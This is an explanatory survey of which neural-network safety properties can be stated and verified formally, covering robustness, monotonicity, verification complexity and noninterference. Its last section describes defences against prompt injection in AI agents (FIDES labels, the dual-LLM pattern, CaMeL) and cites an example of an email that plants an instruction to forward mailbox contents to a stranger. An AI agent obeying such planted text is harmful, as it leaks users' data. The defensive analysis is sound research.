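# Which Safety Properties of Neural Networks Can Be Stated Formally

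## What it takes to state a property formally

A formal specification is an exact mathematical condition that a system either meets or fails. Engineers have written such conditions for software and hardware for decades, and they use formal verification, meaning mathematical proof, to show that a design meets them. Researchers began to apply these methods to neural networks once people were using the networks in cars, clinics and lending decisions. Neural networks are harder to specify than something like a payroll program, whose programmer can usually say what it should do, because developers train networks on examples, often for tasks that nobody could write down as rules. Some requirements can still be stated mathematically with little loss, such as the requirement that a tiny change to a photograph not change its label. Honesty, harmlessness and the absence of hidden goals have proved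 much harder to formalize, and much of the worry about advanced AI concerns these properties.

### The network as a function

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed function that maps a list of numbers $x$ to another list $f(x)$. Training chooses the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the function. In a feed-forward network, the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

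*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, presents a small ReLU network that computes $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$, which always equals the larger of its two inputs. A second network with the same structure but different weights returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. "This network computes the maximum" can be stated exactly as $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ for all $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second network fails this condition. If approximate answers are acceptable, the condition must specify the allowed error and the range of inputs to be exact.

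A chatbot can be described the same way, with one extra step. Its network returns probabilities for the next piece of text, and ordinary software picks a piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

### What a property can be about

The simplest properties concern one run at a time. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a run as a sequence of states, called a trace, and a system as the set $T$ of all its traces. A trace property is a set $P$ of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it when $T \subseteq P$. Their example is the rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Whether a run is acceptable depends only on that run, so a single bad run proves a violation. For a feed-forward neural network, a run is an input together with its output.

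Other properties depend on several runs together. If a service contract requires the mean response time in each run to stay under one second, that is a trace property. If the contract instead bounds the mean over all runs, a slow run may be acceptable provided enough of the others are fast, so it can't be judged alone. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set $\mathbf{H}$ of allowed systems, and the system satisfies it when $T \in \mathbf{H}$.

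If a system meets a trace property and an engineer removes some of its possible behaviors, the resulting system still meets that property. The same may not be true of a hyperproperty. For example, a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit satisfies the policy that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. If an engineer removes the options to output a fixed 0 or a fixed 1, the program always outputs the secret and violates the policy, even though the original program allowed every remaining behavior.

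A property can also concern the inputs a network will typically receive. Whether "at most 5 percent of the labels are wrong" is true, for example, depends on where the images come from. Kawamoto's *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) treats each possible dataset as a world in which a logical formula is true or false. People can check such a formula on a finite dataset by counting, but they can only draw samples from the unlimited population behind the dataset.

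A formal property can also describe a network's internals as well as its inputs and outputs. It might require that a certain neuron respond to a certain input, or it might describe a circuit, a part of the network that researchers believe performs a particular task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is an attempt to find circuits automatically and attach provable guarantees to them.

Finally, a property can be about what happens in the world. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey from 2018, take an automatic emergency brake in which a network spots obstacles. Their specification does not mention the network at all:

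$$G\,[\,\text{car moving} \Rightarrow \text{distance}(\text{car}, \text{obstacle}) > \Delta\,]$$

Here $G$ means "at all times" and $\Delta$ is the minimum safe distance. To prove such a property, an engineer also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings.

Stating properties about actions and outcomes requires a few more terms. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how each depends on others. In a model of lending, for example, income might depend on occupation, and the bank's decision on income. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting income to 50,000 by intervention may change the decision, but it does not change the occupation. A policy is a rule that takes what a system has observed so far and returns an action, or a probability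 for each possible action. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, so "pursuing a goal" can mean choosing the policy with the highest expected utility.

### Stating, checking and wanting

People who ask whether safety "can be formalized" may be asking whether anyone can state the property, whether anyone can check it, or whether the stated property is the one they wanted. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others.

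The well-known impossibility results concern checking whether a network has a property. The usual problem is to decide whether any input that meets one condition produces an output that meets another, which defines unsafe outputs. Bollig shows that an algorithm can always decide this in principle for ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit has two cases (a negative sum gives zero, a positive sum passes through), and each case is a linear equation, so the whole network can be written as a formula in a logic that a computer can decide. For the most popular kinds of network and property, the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case running time can grow very quickly with network size. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks beyond a few million neurons remain a challenge. For networks with a wider set of nonlinear functions,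 nobody knows whether a decision algorithm exists, because the question is equivalent to an open problem in logic about the exponential function. For recurrent networks, which read sequences of any length, no algorithm can decide in general even whether a network ever answers "yes".

Verification looks even harder for agents. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) claim to prove that no algorithm can predict whether a language model coupled to a general-purpose computer will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If memory and running time have fixed limits, the question becomes decidable but remains intractable. They add that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely together.

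A question must be stated exactly before anyone can prove it undecidable, so undecidability results don't show that the properties are vague. A property can also be stated formally even if verification tools can't express it. A verifier proves that a system meets a formal specification, or bounds the probability that it does. Most verifiers for neural networks accept properties written in a shared language called VNN-LIB. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) points out that this language cannot express hyperproperties, though mathematicians can easily write them on paper.

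No proof about a network can show whether an exact condition is the one people wanted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares a policy's score under the human objective, $G_H(\pi)$, with its score under the specified criterion, $G_S(\pi)$. The two scores will nearly always differ for some policies, but the criterion is a bad proxy only if optimizing $G_S$ can select a policy that people would not accept. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the property people care about. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), even one person with clear and fixed preferences runs this risk, because a system may rigidly optimize the literal wording of a slightly wrong specification.

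### The test: who decides the next case?

A safety property can be stated formally if people can make a finite number of choices in advance, such as setting a threshold or listing the protected data, and the resulting condition then determines the answer in every case without further human judgment. A property can pass this test even if a computer could not find the answer in reasonable time.

"Finite" here has to mean a list that people could really draw up. There are $256^{784}$ possible gray pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, more than $10^{1888}$. Nobody could fill in a table with a human label for each one. But the table would be finite, so on a literal reading it would make "this is a picture of a dog" a formal property.

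"The output list is sorted" passes easily. For an input $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and an output $y_1,\dots,y_m$, Bollig writes:

$$\bigwedge_{i<j} y_i \le y_j \;\wedge\; \bigvee_{\pi} \bigwedge_{i} x_i = y_{\pi(i)}$$

The left half requires that the output never decrease, and the right half requires that some reordering $\pi$ turn the output back into the input. Almost the only choice people have to make is whether to sort in ascending or descending order. But without the right half, which a hurried author might well omit, a network that returns only zeros satisfies the specification.

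"The label survives a change of at most 0.1 per pixel" also passes, but it requires more choices. For an image $x$, the condition is that every $x'$ with $|x_i - x'_i| \le 0.1$ at each pixel $i$ gets the same label as $x$. People must choose the images, the number 0.1 and how to measure a change. Bollig's robustness formula sums the changes over all pixels, which gives a different property, since 0.1 per pixel permits a total change of 78.4 in the 784-pixel picture. Once these choices are made, no one needs to look at a picture to decide whether the condition holds. The condition does not require the label to be right, so a network that gives every image the same label satisfies it.

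A property is harder to state formally when it requires the network to give the right label. Bollig remarks that if people could write down when a picture shows a dog, they probably would not need the network. Seshia and colleagues think a specification for tasks that mimic human perception is very hard, if not impossible, to write. Kawamoto builds formulas from atomic propositions, the basic true-or-false statements of a logical rule, and concedes that some of them, such as "this image is a panda", have no mathematical definition. A rule built from such propositions can be exact, but its grounding, the link between the propositions and the world, still depends on human judgment.

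"The answer is helpful" is the hardest of these properties to state formally. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) assumes a predicate $\phi$ that is true of helpful and harmless answers, while granting that in practice both qualities depend on the perspectives of users and societies. The formula "$\phi(f(x))$ for all $x$" therefore leaves the difficult part, defining $\phi$, undone. A team could require that an answer be on topic, contain no factual errors and run under 300 words, but someone would still have to judge whether those criteria suit a request for help with a eulogy, or a question whose accurate answer would be no use to a frightened person. *Containment Verification* (2026) draws a similar boundary. It covers conditions on an agent's typed actions and the system's state, but leaves out truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation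 because they require interpreting what the output means.

appliedAI's *Neuro Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* offers a way around this. It puts a second network, called a reference network, inside the specification to stand for a high-level concept. One could train a reference network on human ratings of helpfulness, freeze it, and require that it score every answer above 0.8. After these one-time choices, every later case has a definite verdict, so the new property passes the test. But the property is about agreement with the reference network, which is a proxy with its own errors, and a system under optimization may find them. Any concept can be made exact this way, so passing the test means little until someone has also checked whether the property is the one people wanted.

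### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, lists his four criteria for a good one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to serve its intended uses. It should be exact. It should be fruitful, meaning that it supports general laws and connects with established theories, and, other things being equal, it should be simple. Each criterion is a matter of degree, and some similarity can be given up for the sake of the others. For example, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and biologists gained by leaving them out.

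On this view there is no single correct replacement, and several can coexist. Seshia and colleagues list three for "fair" alone. The first requires that similar people get similar decisions, and the second that the probability of a decision not depend on a sensitive attribute such as gender. The third requires that a person's decision stay the same if the attribute is changed in a causal model. All three are exact, and choosing among them is a one-time decision that can't be made mathematically.

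The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many of the old problems came from the imprecision of ordinary language, so nothing was lost when they disappeared. That reply is decent for confirmation or probability but much weaker for safety. A biologist loses nothing by no longer counting whales as fish, but if an engineer defines "harm" in a way that excludes some clear injuries, people still suffer those injuries. Similarity to the ordinary concept therefore deserves more weight here than Carnap gave it, and a definition that is elegant and easy to prove things about may still be bad.

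### Earlier attempts to sort properties

The 2018 survey by Seshia and colleagues sorted specifications for deep networks into ten overlapping classes by meaning: system-level requirements, robustness, input-output relations, invariance (a car is still classified as a car when it moves across the picture), monotonicity (a higher income never hurts a loan application), fairness, assumptions about the input distribution, test coverage, rules about behavior over time, and properties of the learning algorithm. They also sorted these classes by the number of runs involved. Robustness around one fixed input is a trace property, which concerns single runs, while robustness for all inputs is a hyperproperty, because it compares pairs of runs. They note that conditions on pairs are in theory not much harder to verify than conditions on single runs. Fairness and average-case robustness are probabilistic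 hyperproperties.

The survey was written when "neural network" mostly meant a classifier or a controller, and it does not cover honesty, manipulation or hidden goals. Verification work did not later spread across the ten classes either. According to *The CAISAR Platform*, research as of 2025 still concentrated on a narrow set of properties, above all local robustness, which requires that small changes to a given input not alter the answer.

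A different classification, covering safety as a whole, came out of a 2021 debate in the effective altruism movement over whether people worried about AI should train in formal verification. Safety is formally specifiable if people will someday write it down and also find a computational version. It is informally specifiable if they will write it down, in mathematics or philosophy, but no computational version is possible. It is nonspecifiable if they will never write it down. The person who proposed these categories was pessimistic about formal verification as a remedy for existential risk, and conceded that the line between formally and informally specifiable safety might only reflect the tools available.

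As that concession suggests, the division does not separate stating a property from checking it, so a property that someone has defined exactly but cannot compute is classed as "informal." It also classifies safety as a whole, although its parts can fall into different classes. For example, a developer may have an exact condition for which files an agent may access but none for whether its advice is honest.

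## Robustness, monotonicity and other properties of inputs and outputs

Most of what engineers have proved about trained networks has one form. They choose a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$, the input condition, and a requirement $\psi$ on the answers, the output condition. Then they ask whether

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}:\ \psi(f(x))$$

A verifier usually negates the property and searches for a counterexample, an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output violates $\psi$. The property holds if the verifier proves that no counterexample exists. Once someone has written down $\mathcal{X}$ and $\psi$, nobody has to judge individual cases. Writing them down is easiest when each input number represents a quantity people understand, such as a speed or a distance.

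### Rules that people can write by hand

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its networks have become a standard test for verifiers. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and returns five scores, one for each possible turn advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives an example of a rule for such a system: if an intruding aircraft approaches from the left, the network should turn the aircraft right. An engineer can make this exact by turning "approaches from the left" into a range for each input and "turn right" into a comparison of scores:

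$$\bigwedge_{i=1}^{5} a_i \le x_i \le b_i \;\Rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{k} y_{\text{right}} \le y_k$$

An engineer chooses the ten numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$ once. If the ranges are too narrow, the rule omits some real approaches from the left, and a proof of the rule won't reveal the omission.

Researchers check ten hand-written rules on 45 ACAS Xu networks, four of them on every network and six on one network each, which makes 186 cases. Verifying them originally took seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from an annual contest in which research teams run their verifiers on shared problems. Three tools settled all 186 cases, with a limit of about two minutes per case. The rule held in 139 cases and failed in 47. After a failure, an engineer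 still has to decide whether the network or the rule is wrong.

Other benchmarks in the competition are similar. In one, a network predicts settings for an electricity grid, and its predictions must obey the laws of physics and equipment limits. For example, the power arriving at each node must match the flows in its connections, within a tolerance.

No such rules can be written for labeling photographs or, in Albarghouthi's example, translating from English to Hindi. Researchers who work on images and text therefore turned to a property that can be stated without describing the task.

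### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an input $x_0$ if no small change to $x_0$ changes the answer. For a radius $\varepsilon$ and a norm $\|\cdot\|$, which is a way to measure the size of a change, the condition is:

$$\forall x:\ \|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x)=\text{class}(x_0)$$

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to check by hand:

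$$f(x_1,x_2)=2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1)-\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$$

A positive score means class A. At the point $(1, 0.2)$ the score is $2-1.2=0.8$, so the network outputs class A. Suppose each input may change by up to $r$.

The fastest way to look for a proof is to carry ranges through the network instead of single numbers. With $r=0.1$, $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between 1.0 and 1.4. The score is then at least $2\times0.9-1.4=0.4$, so every point in the region gets the answer A. For general $r$, this lower bound is $0.8-4r$, which is positive when $r$ is below 0.2.

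The network is in fact robust up to a radius of 0.4. Throughout that region both ReLU units receive positive inputs and pass them on unchanged, so the score simplifies to $2x_1-(x_1+x_2)=x_1-x_2$. Its lowest value within radius $r$ is $0.8-2r$, which reaches zero when $r=0.4$, at the point $(0.6, 0.6)$.

Interval bounds certify only half of the radius because they are computed separately for each unit, although both units depend on the same $x_1$. At $r=0.3$ they give a lower bound of $-0.4$, but the score could only be that low if $x_1$ were 0.7 in one unit and 1.3 in the other. The method is sound, meaning that it never certifies a network that lacks the property, but incomplete, meaning that it sometimes fails to certify a network that has it. The result at $r=0.3$ is "unknown", which is not evidence of a fault.

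More careful methods recover the lost precision. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes one called CROWN, which bounds the output by linear functions of the original inputs and so keeps track of shared variables. In this example, it would find $x_1-x_2$ and the full 0.4. When a unit might be either on or off, CROWN has to approximate it with straight lines and loses precision again.

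A complete method always proves or disproves the property if it has enough time. The usual complete method, branch and bound, splits the problem into pieces and bounds each one separately. For $r=0.3$, one can split the range of $x_1$ at 0.85 and 1.0. Interval bounds then give lower limits of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.2 on the three pieces, which together prove the property. As $r$ gets closer to 0.4, the proof needs more and more pieces.

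A Lipschitz bound is a related property that covers all inputs at once. It requires that for some constant $K$

$$\forall x,x':\ |f(x)-f(x')|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

If it holds, a score of 0.8 cannot reach zero within a distance of $0.8/K$. If we measure a change by the largest change to any one input, the smallest valid $K$ for the small network is 2, which again gives a distance of 0.4. Finding the smallest $K$ for a large network is hard. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers is easier, but here it gives $2\times3=6$, which guarantees a distance of only 0.13.

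### What people choose

People have to choose the norm, the radius and usually the label of the centre point. The norm alone can change the result a lot. If we measure a perturbation by the sum of the absolute changes to both inputs, the same network at the same point is robust up to a radius of 0.8.

Researchers who work on images often use a radius such as 2/255 or 8/255 per color value, which is small enough that a person would give the changed picture the same label. Larger radii are much harder to certify. Ladner and colleagues list results for one of the best certifiable classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At 2/255, a network that labels 84 percent of test images correctly is provably robust on 66 percent. At 8/255, a network of the same design labels 57 percent correctly and is provably robust on 35 percent.

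Because the formula does not require the label to be right, a network can be proved robust even if it gives the same wrong class throughout the region. Many definitions therefore require the correct class throughout the region, which means someone must label each centre point. If the points come from a fixed list, they only need to be labelled once, but the specification then covers only the neighbourhoods of those points.

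These properties are harder to state for text, because rewording a sentence is not a small change in any obvious norm. One VNN-COMP benchmark includes a classifier that should recognize when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark's designers generated variants of each question by editing characters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases. They turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing all of them. The classifier must give every point in the box the same label. The box is a proxy for sameness of meaning, since it contains points that correspond to no sentence and may leave out rewordings that nobody generated.

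### Labeled examples as a specification

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) calls this approach "data as specification" and argues that it overfits. In one example from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a training image of a 1 has an adversarial neighbor at a distance of 0.2 per pixel. The network reads this altered copy as an 8, so no certified region around the training image can reach that far. But new images of a 1 usually lie much further away, because people write the digit in different places and at different angles. The certified neighborhoods of all the MNIST training images contained none of the test images.

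One proposal is to specify a class by which neurons inside the network are active. A neural activation pattern is a pair of sets of neurons, $(A, D)$. An input follows the pattern if every neuron in $A$ is active and every neuron in $D$ is inactive, whatever the other neurons do. The pattern for the digit 0 comes from running the training images of 0 through the network. A neuron goes in $A$ if at least a share $\delta$ of the images activates it, and in $D$ if at most $1-\delta$ does. A verifier can then try to prove that every input that follows the pattern gets the label 0, however far it is from any training image.

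People choose $\delta$, and their choice affects how many images follow the pattern. With $\delta=1$, 967 of the 980 test images of a 0 follow it, but so do 20 images of other digits. With $\delta=0.99$ the numbers are 775 and 1, and with $\delta=0.9$ they are 111 and 0. The share drops quickly because the threshold applies to each neuron separately and an image has to meet the pattern's condition on every neuron. Geng and colleagues verified patterns that covered up to 84 percent of the MNIST test images. On CIFAR-10, they verified a radius ten times larger by adding a pattern to an ordinary robustness condition.

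These are large gains in coverage, but the specification now comes from the network it is supposed to test. If the network confuses two kinds of image internally, the pattern will confuse them too. Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that follows their verified pattern for 1. They present it as a sign that data can be imperfect too, and the image may well be ambiguous. The proof only establishes that inputs with a certain internal state get a certain label, so a person still has to look at the image to judge whether its label is right.

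### Monotonicity

Monotonicity does without both centre points and labels. It requires that raising one input never lower the output when the other inputs stay the same:

$$x_j \le x'_j \ \wedge\ x_i = x'_i \text{ for all } i\neq j \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\le f(x')$$

A lender might want a credit score to be monotonic in income, and a database engineer might want monotonicity in a network that estimates how many records match a query. People choose once which inputs the property covers and whether the output should rise or fall with them, and that choice can be wrong in unusual cases. An applicant who reports ten times the normal income for their occupation may be committing fraud, so a lender could reasonably want the score to fall.

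The score of the small network from the robustness example increases with $x_1$ near $(1, 0.2)$, but not everywhere. With $x_2=1$, it falls from 0 to $-1$ as $x_1$ rises from $-1$ to 0. Proving monotonicity near selected points, as some benchmarks require, therefore does not prove it everywhere.

A property can also hold for a mathematical function but fail for the program that computes it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* illustrates this with SoftSign, the function $x/(|x|+1)$, which is a common substitute for the S-shaped sigmoid functions that some networks use and takes less computation. SoftSign always increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input about 0.000003 larger gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994. A developer could allow for this tiny decrease by adding a tolerance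 to the definition of monotonicity.

However, tolerances can cause problems. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that lay slightly outside the input condition, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another refuted it with one of these counterexamples. Since 2026 the organizers have required the input to meet its condition exactly.

### What VNN-LIB can and cannot express

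Monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds are hyperproperties because they compare two runs of a network. VNN-LIB 1.0, the version in use until 2026, could not state them directly. A typical VNN-LIB 1.0 specification gave a range for each input, then either gave ranges for the outputs or required one output to be the lowest. It could not refer to two networks, or to two uses of the same network, so it could not express "the compressed copy of this network stays within 0.125 of the original".

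Benchmark designers often got around these limits by changing the network. The rules for the electricity grid involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 lacks, so the designers built the calculation into extra layers. In another case, the allowed output depended on the input, so the designers added a connection that copied the input to the output. *The CAISAR Platform* describes a tool that automates these changes, so engineers can write a property in a richer language and still use existing verifiers.

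VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification. The 2026 competition included a set of monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu that exist only in the new version. Many of the old restrictions on what could be specified therefore came from the notation.

Extending the notation does not solve the problem of grounding, because the formulas still describe numbers that enter and leave networks. *The CAISAR Platform* points out that software often rescales inputs before they reach the network, and that VNN-LIB 1.0 has no place to record the rescaling. As a result, a proof may cover a different input region from the one the engineer intended.

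### Why checking is hard, and when it is impossible

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete because a network can encode 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit $\text{ReLU}(c-a-b)$ outputs 1 if the assignment breaks this clause and 0 otherwise. One output of the network can therefore be 1 minus the number of broken clauses, which equals 1 only if the assignment satisfies them all.

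Inputs may also be fractions, so setting all three variables to one half would pass the first check without solving the puzzle. To prevent this, the network computes $\text{ReLU}(a)-\text{ReLU}(2a-1)$ for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and sums the results in a second output. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on all networks could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which no one knows how to do. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks of this kind. Their designer knows the answers in advance, which makes them useful for finding bugs in verifiers.

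The problem is in NP, because once we know which ReLU units are on, the rest is a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. The difficulty is the number of on/off combinations. An ACAS Xu network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$, about $10^{90}$, although a good verifier can rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

Rice's theorem is a more drastic result about ordinary programs. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does. The proof places an arbitrary computation, which may run forever, in front of a program that has the property. Deciding whether the combined program has the property would then reveal whether the computation ever stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can decide in general.

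This argument does not apply to a fixed feed-forward network, because it performs the same finite number of steps on every input. For a ReLU network and a property built from linear inequalities, a computer can in principle check every on-off combination of its ReLUs.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps an internal state. If the state consists of numbers with unlimited digits, the network can store a computer's memory in those digits and carry out one step of a computation for each item it reads. Such a network can be built to answer "yes" if the computation has finished by the end of the sequence. Some sequence then makes it answer "yes" exactly when the computation eventually stops. No algorithm can decide this for every computation, which explains Bollig's undecidability result.

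Undecidability here depends on unlimited length and unlimited precision. Albarghouthi explains that, for a sentence of $n$ words, one can unroll the recurrent network into a feed-forward network with $n$ copies of the same part. Questions about all inputs up to a fixed limit, such as 1,000 words, are then decidable for ReLU networks. Language models have a maximum input length, so the same reasoning applies to a single call to one, but not to an agent with access to an unlimited computer.

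### A claimed conflict between safety, trust and general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use Turing's argument to prove that, under their definitions, no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. A system receives a problem and either answers or abstains. It is safe if it never gives a false answer, and trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has some chance of solving it.

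Suppose a system $A$ judges whether programs always stop, and someone writes a program that runs $A$ on its own code, runs forever if $A$ answers "always stops", and otherwise stops at once. If $A$ answered "always stops", the answer would be false, so a safe $A$ never gives it, and the program therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is safe can follow this proof, but $A$ itself cannot give the correct answer. $A$ is therefore safe and trusted but not an AGI, because it fails to solve a problem that people can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the proof to systems that act randomly, to planning problems, and to systems that give calibrated probabilities instead of firm answers.

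The proof is valid, but its definitions differ from the usual meanings of the words. "Safe" here means what "sound" means for a verifier. By this definition, the interval method is safe, and so are a system that abstains on every question and a system that gives accurate instructions for making a poison.

The definition of AGI is oddly demanding, because a single failure disqualifies a system, even on a problem built from the system's own verdicts. People have the same weakness. If we replace $A$ with a careful mathematician called Alice, she cannot correctly certify the program that does the opposite of what she predicts, though a colleague who trusts her can. A second AI system that assumed $A$ was safe could also certify $A$'s program. The human advantage comes entirely from assuming that $A$ is safe, and if that assumption is false, the human's "provably correct" solution may be wrong.

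Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may be compatible with one another. Their theorem establishes that no sound method for judging programs can also be complete, but it gives no reason to expect that a capable system must be dangerous.

### The size of the networks that verifiers can handle

A network's parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. In VNN-COMP 2026, two tools settled 20 of 21 problems about image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers could vary. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 varying inputs, the best tool settled 160 of 200 problems. The contest also included two vision transformers, which use the same attention mechanism as language models and have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but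 some of the 18 problems about it let only one pixel change.

Verifiers also contain bugs. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The organizers hope eventually to require a proof with each positive verdict.

Language models are far larger. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their sizes, but Kimi K2, whose weights Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than 10 million times as many as the small transformers.

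More hardware helps with part of the gap. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors and computed bounds for a network with over a billion weights, though it had only one hidden layer. Depth is a separate obstacle, because errors in interval bounds can multiply from layer to layer. When they used interval bounds for some intermediate layers of a network with two layers of 256 units, they got almost the same result as with the more precise method. With six such layers, the bounds were off by about 750, far too loose to prove anything useful.

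## Limits on which information may affect an output

Monotonicity compares two runs that differ in one input and requires the output to move in a chosen direction. Noninterference also compares two runs, but it requires the output not to move at all. Suppose a system receives a public input $p$ and a secret $s$, and an outsider can observe only its public output, $f_{\text{pub}}(p,s)$. The condition is:

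$$\forall p, s, s':\ f_{\text{pub}}(p,s)=f_{\text{pub}}(p,s')$$

An outsider learns nothing about a secret from a system whose output would be the same whatever the secret was. The idea goes back to *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982). SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, credits it with giving a formal basis to military systems that hold data at several levels of secrecy.

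Clarkson and Schneider give secure information flow as an example of a policy that trace properties cannot express. The earlier program that could output 0, 1 or a secret bit shows why. It leaked the secret only after an engineer removed some of its behaviors, but removing behaviors never breaks a trace property. Noninterference is therefore a hyperproperty, and a counterexample always consists of two runs with the same public input, different secrets and different public outputs.

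Language models choose their text at random, so for them the condition has to compare probabilities: each public output must be equally likely whatever the secret is. (Differential privacy, also a comparison of runs, lets the probabilities differ by a bounded amount.)

Once people choose which inputs are secret and what an outsider can observe, the formula determines whether a network satisfies the condition. Either choice can be wrong. If the observable outputs don't include response times, a proof doesn't rule out leaks through them. The condition also restricts only the use of the secret input, so a lending network that never receives an applicant's gender satisfies it for gender, even if the network can infer gender from occupation.

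### Cutting the connections from a secret

In the following network, the secret reaches the output through two connections, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

$$f(p,s)=p+w_1 s+w_2 s$$

Removing both connections makes the network noninterfering, and anyone can confirm this from its structure. But the network is also noninterfering when $w_1=3$ and $w_2=-3$, because the two contributions cancel for every $s$. Cutting every connection from the secret is therefore sufficient but not necessary for noninterference. The exact condition here is $w_1+w_2=0$.

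However, small errors can break the cancellation. Weights of 3 and $-2.999$ leave $0.001s$ in the output, and an outsider who knows $p$ can work out $s$. Even weights that cancel exactly can leak information about the secret because of rounding. With $p=1$ and $s=10^{20}$, a program that adds from left to right rounds $1+3\times10^{20}$ to $3\times10^{20}$, subtracts $3\times10^{20}$ and returns 0. With $s=0$ it returns 1, so the output depends on the secret. Security engineers often prefer the stricter condition because it is easier to check and still holds under rounding, even though it rejects some systems that leak nothing.

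### Labels on the data an agent handles

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as functions that search a mailbox or send a message. Engineers can control what enters the model's context (the text it receives) and which tool calls go through. They can't usefully cut connections inside the model, because any word in the context may affect any word of the response.

Much of this work aims to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent was only supposed to read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward a message from the mailbox to a stranger. The noninterference formula also covers this case if "untrusted"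 replaces "secret" and "consequential action" replaces "public output".

The FIDES system attaches two labels to each piece of data. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If one document is open to Alice, Bob and Carol and another to Bob, Carol and Dan, anything derived from both may go only to Bob and Carol. The model's response gets the combined label of its whole context. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels. It can be set to allow a consequential action only if the context is trusted, and a message only if all its recipients may read its contents.

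In the email example, these checks stop the attack, but they also stop the task, because the agent's context becomes untrusted once it reads the emails and it can no longer send anything. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern as a way around this. A planning model can call tools but never receives untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The planner refers to the emails only by a variable name. It has the quarantined model summarize that variable and the mail tool send the result to the manager. An injected instruction can corrupt the summary but cannot change the recipient.

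CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds on this pattern. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the planner turns the user's request into a Python program before receiving any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks which values depend on which sources, and checks security policies at each tool call.

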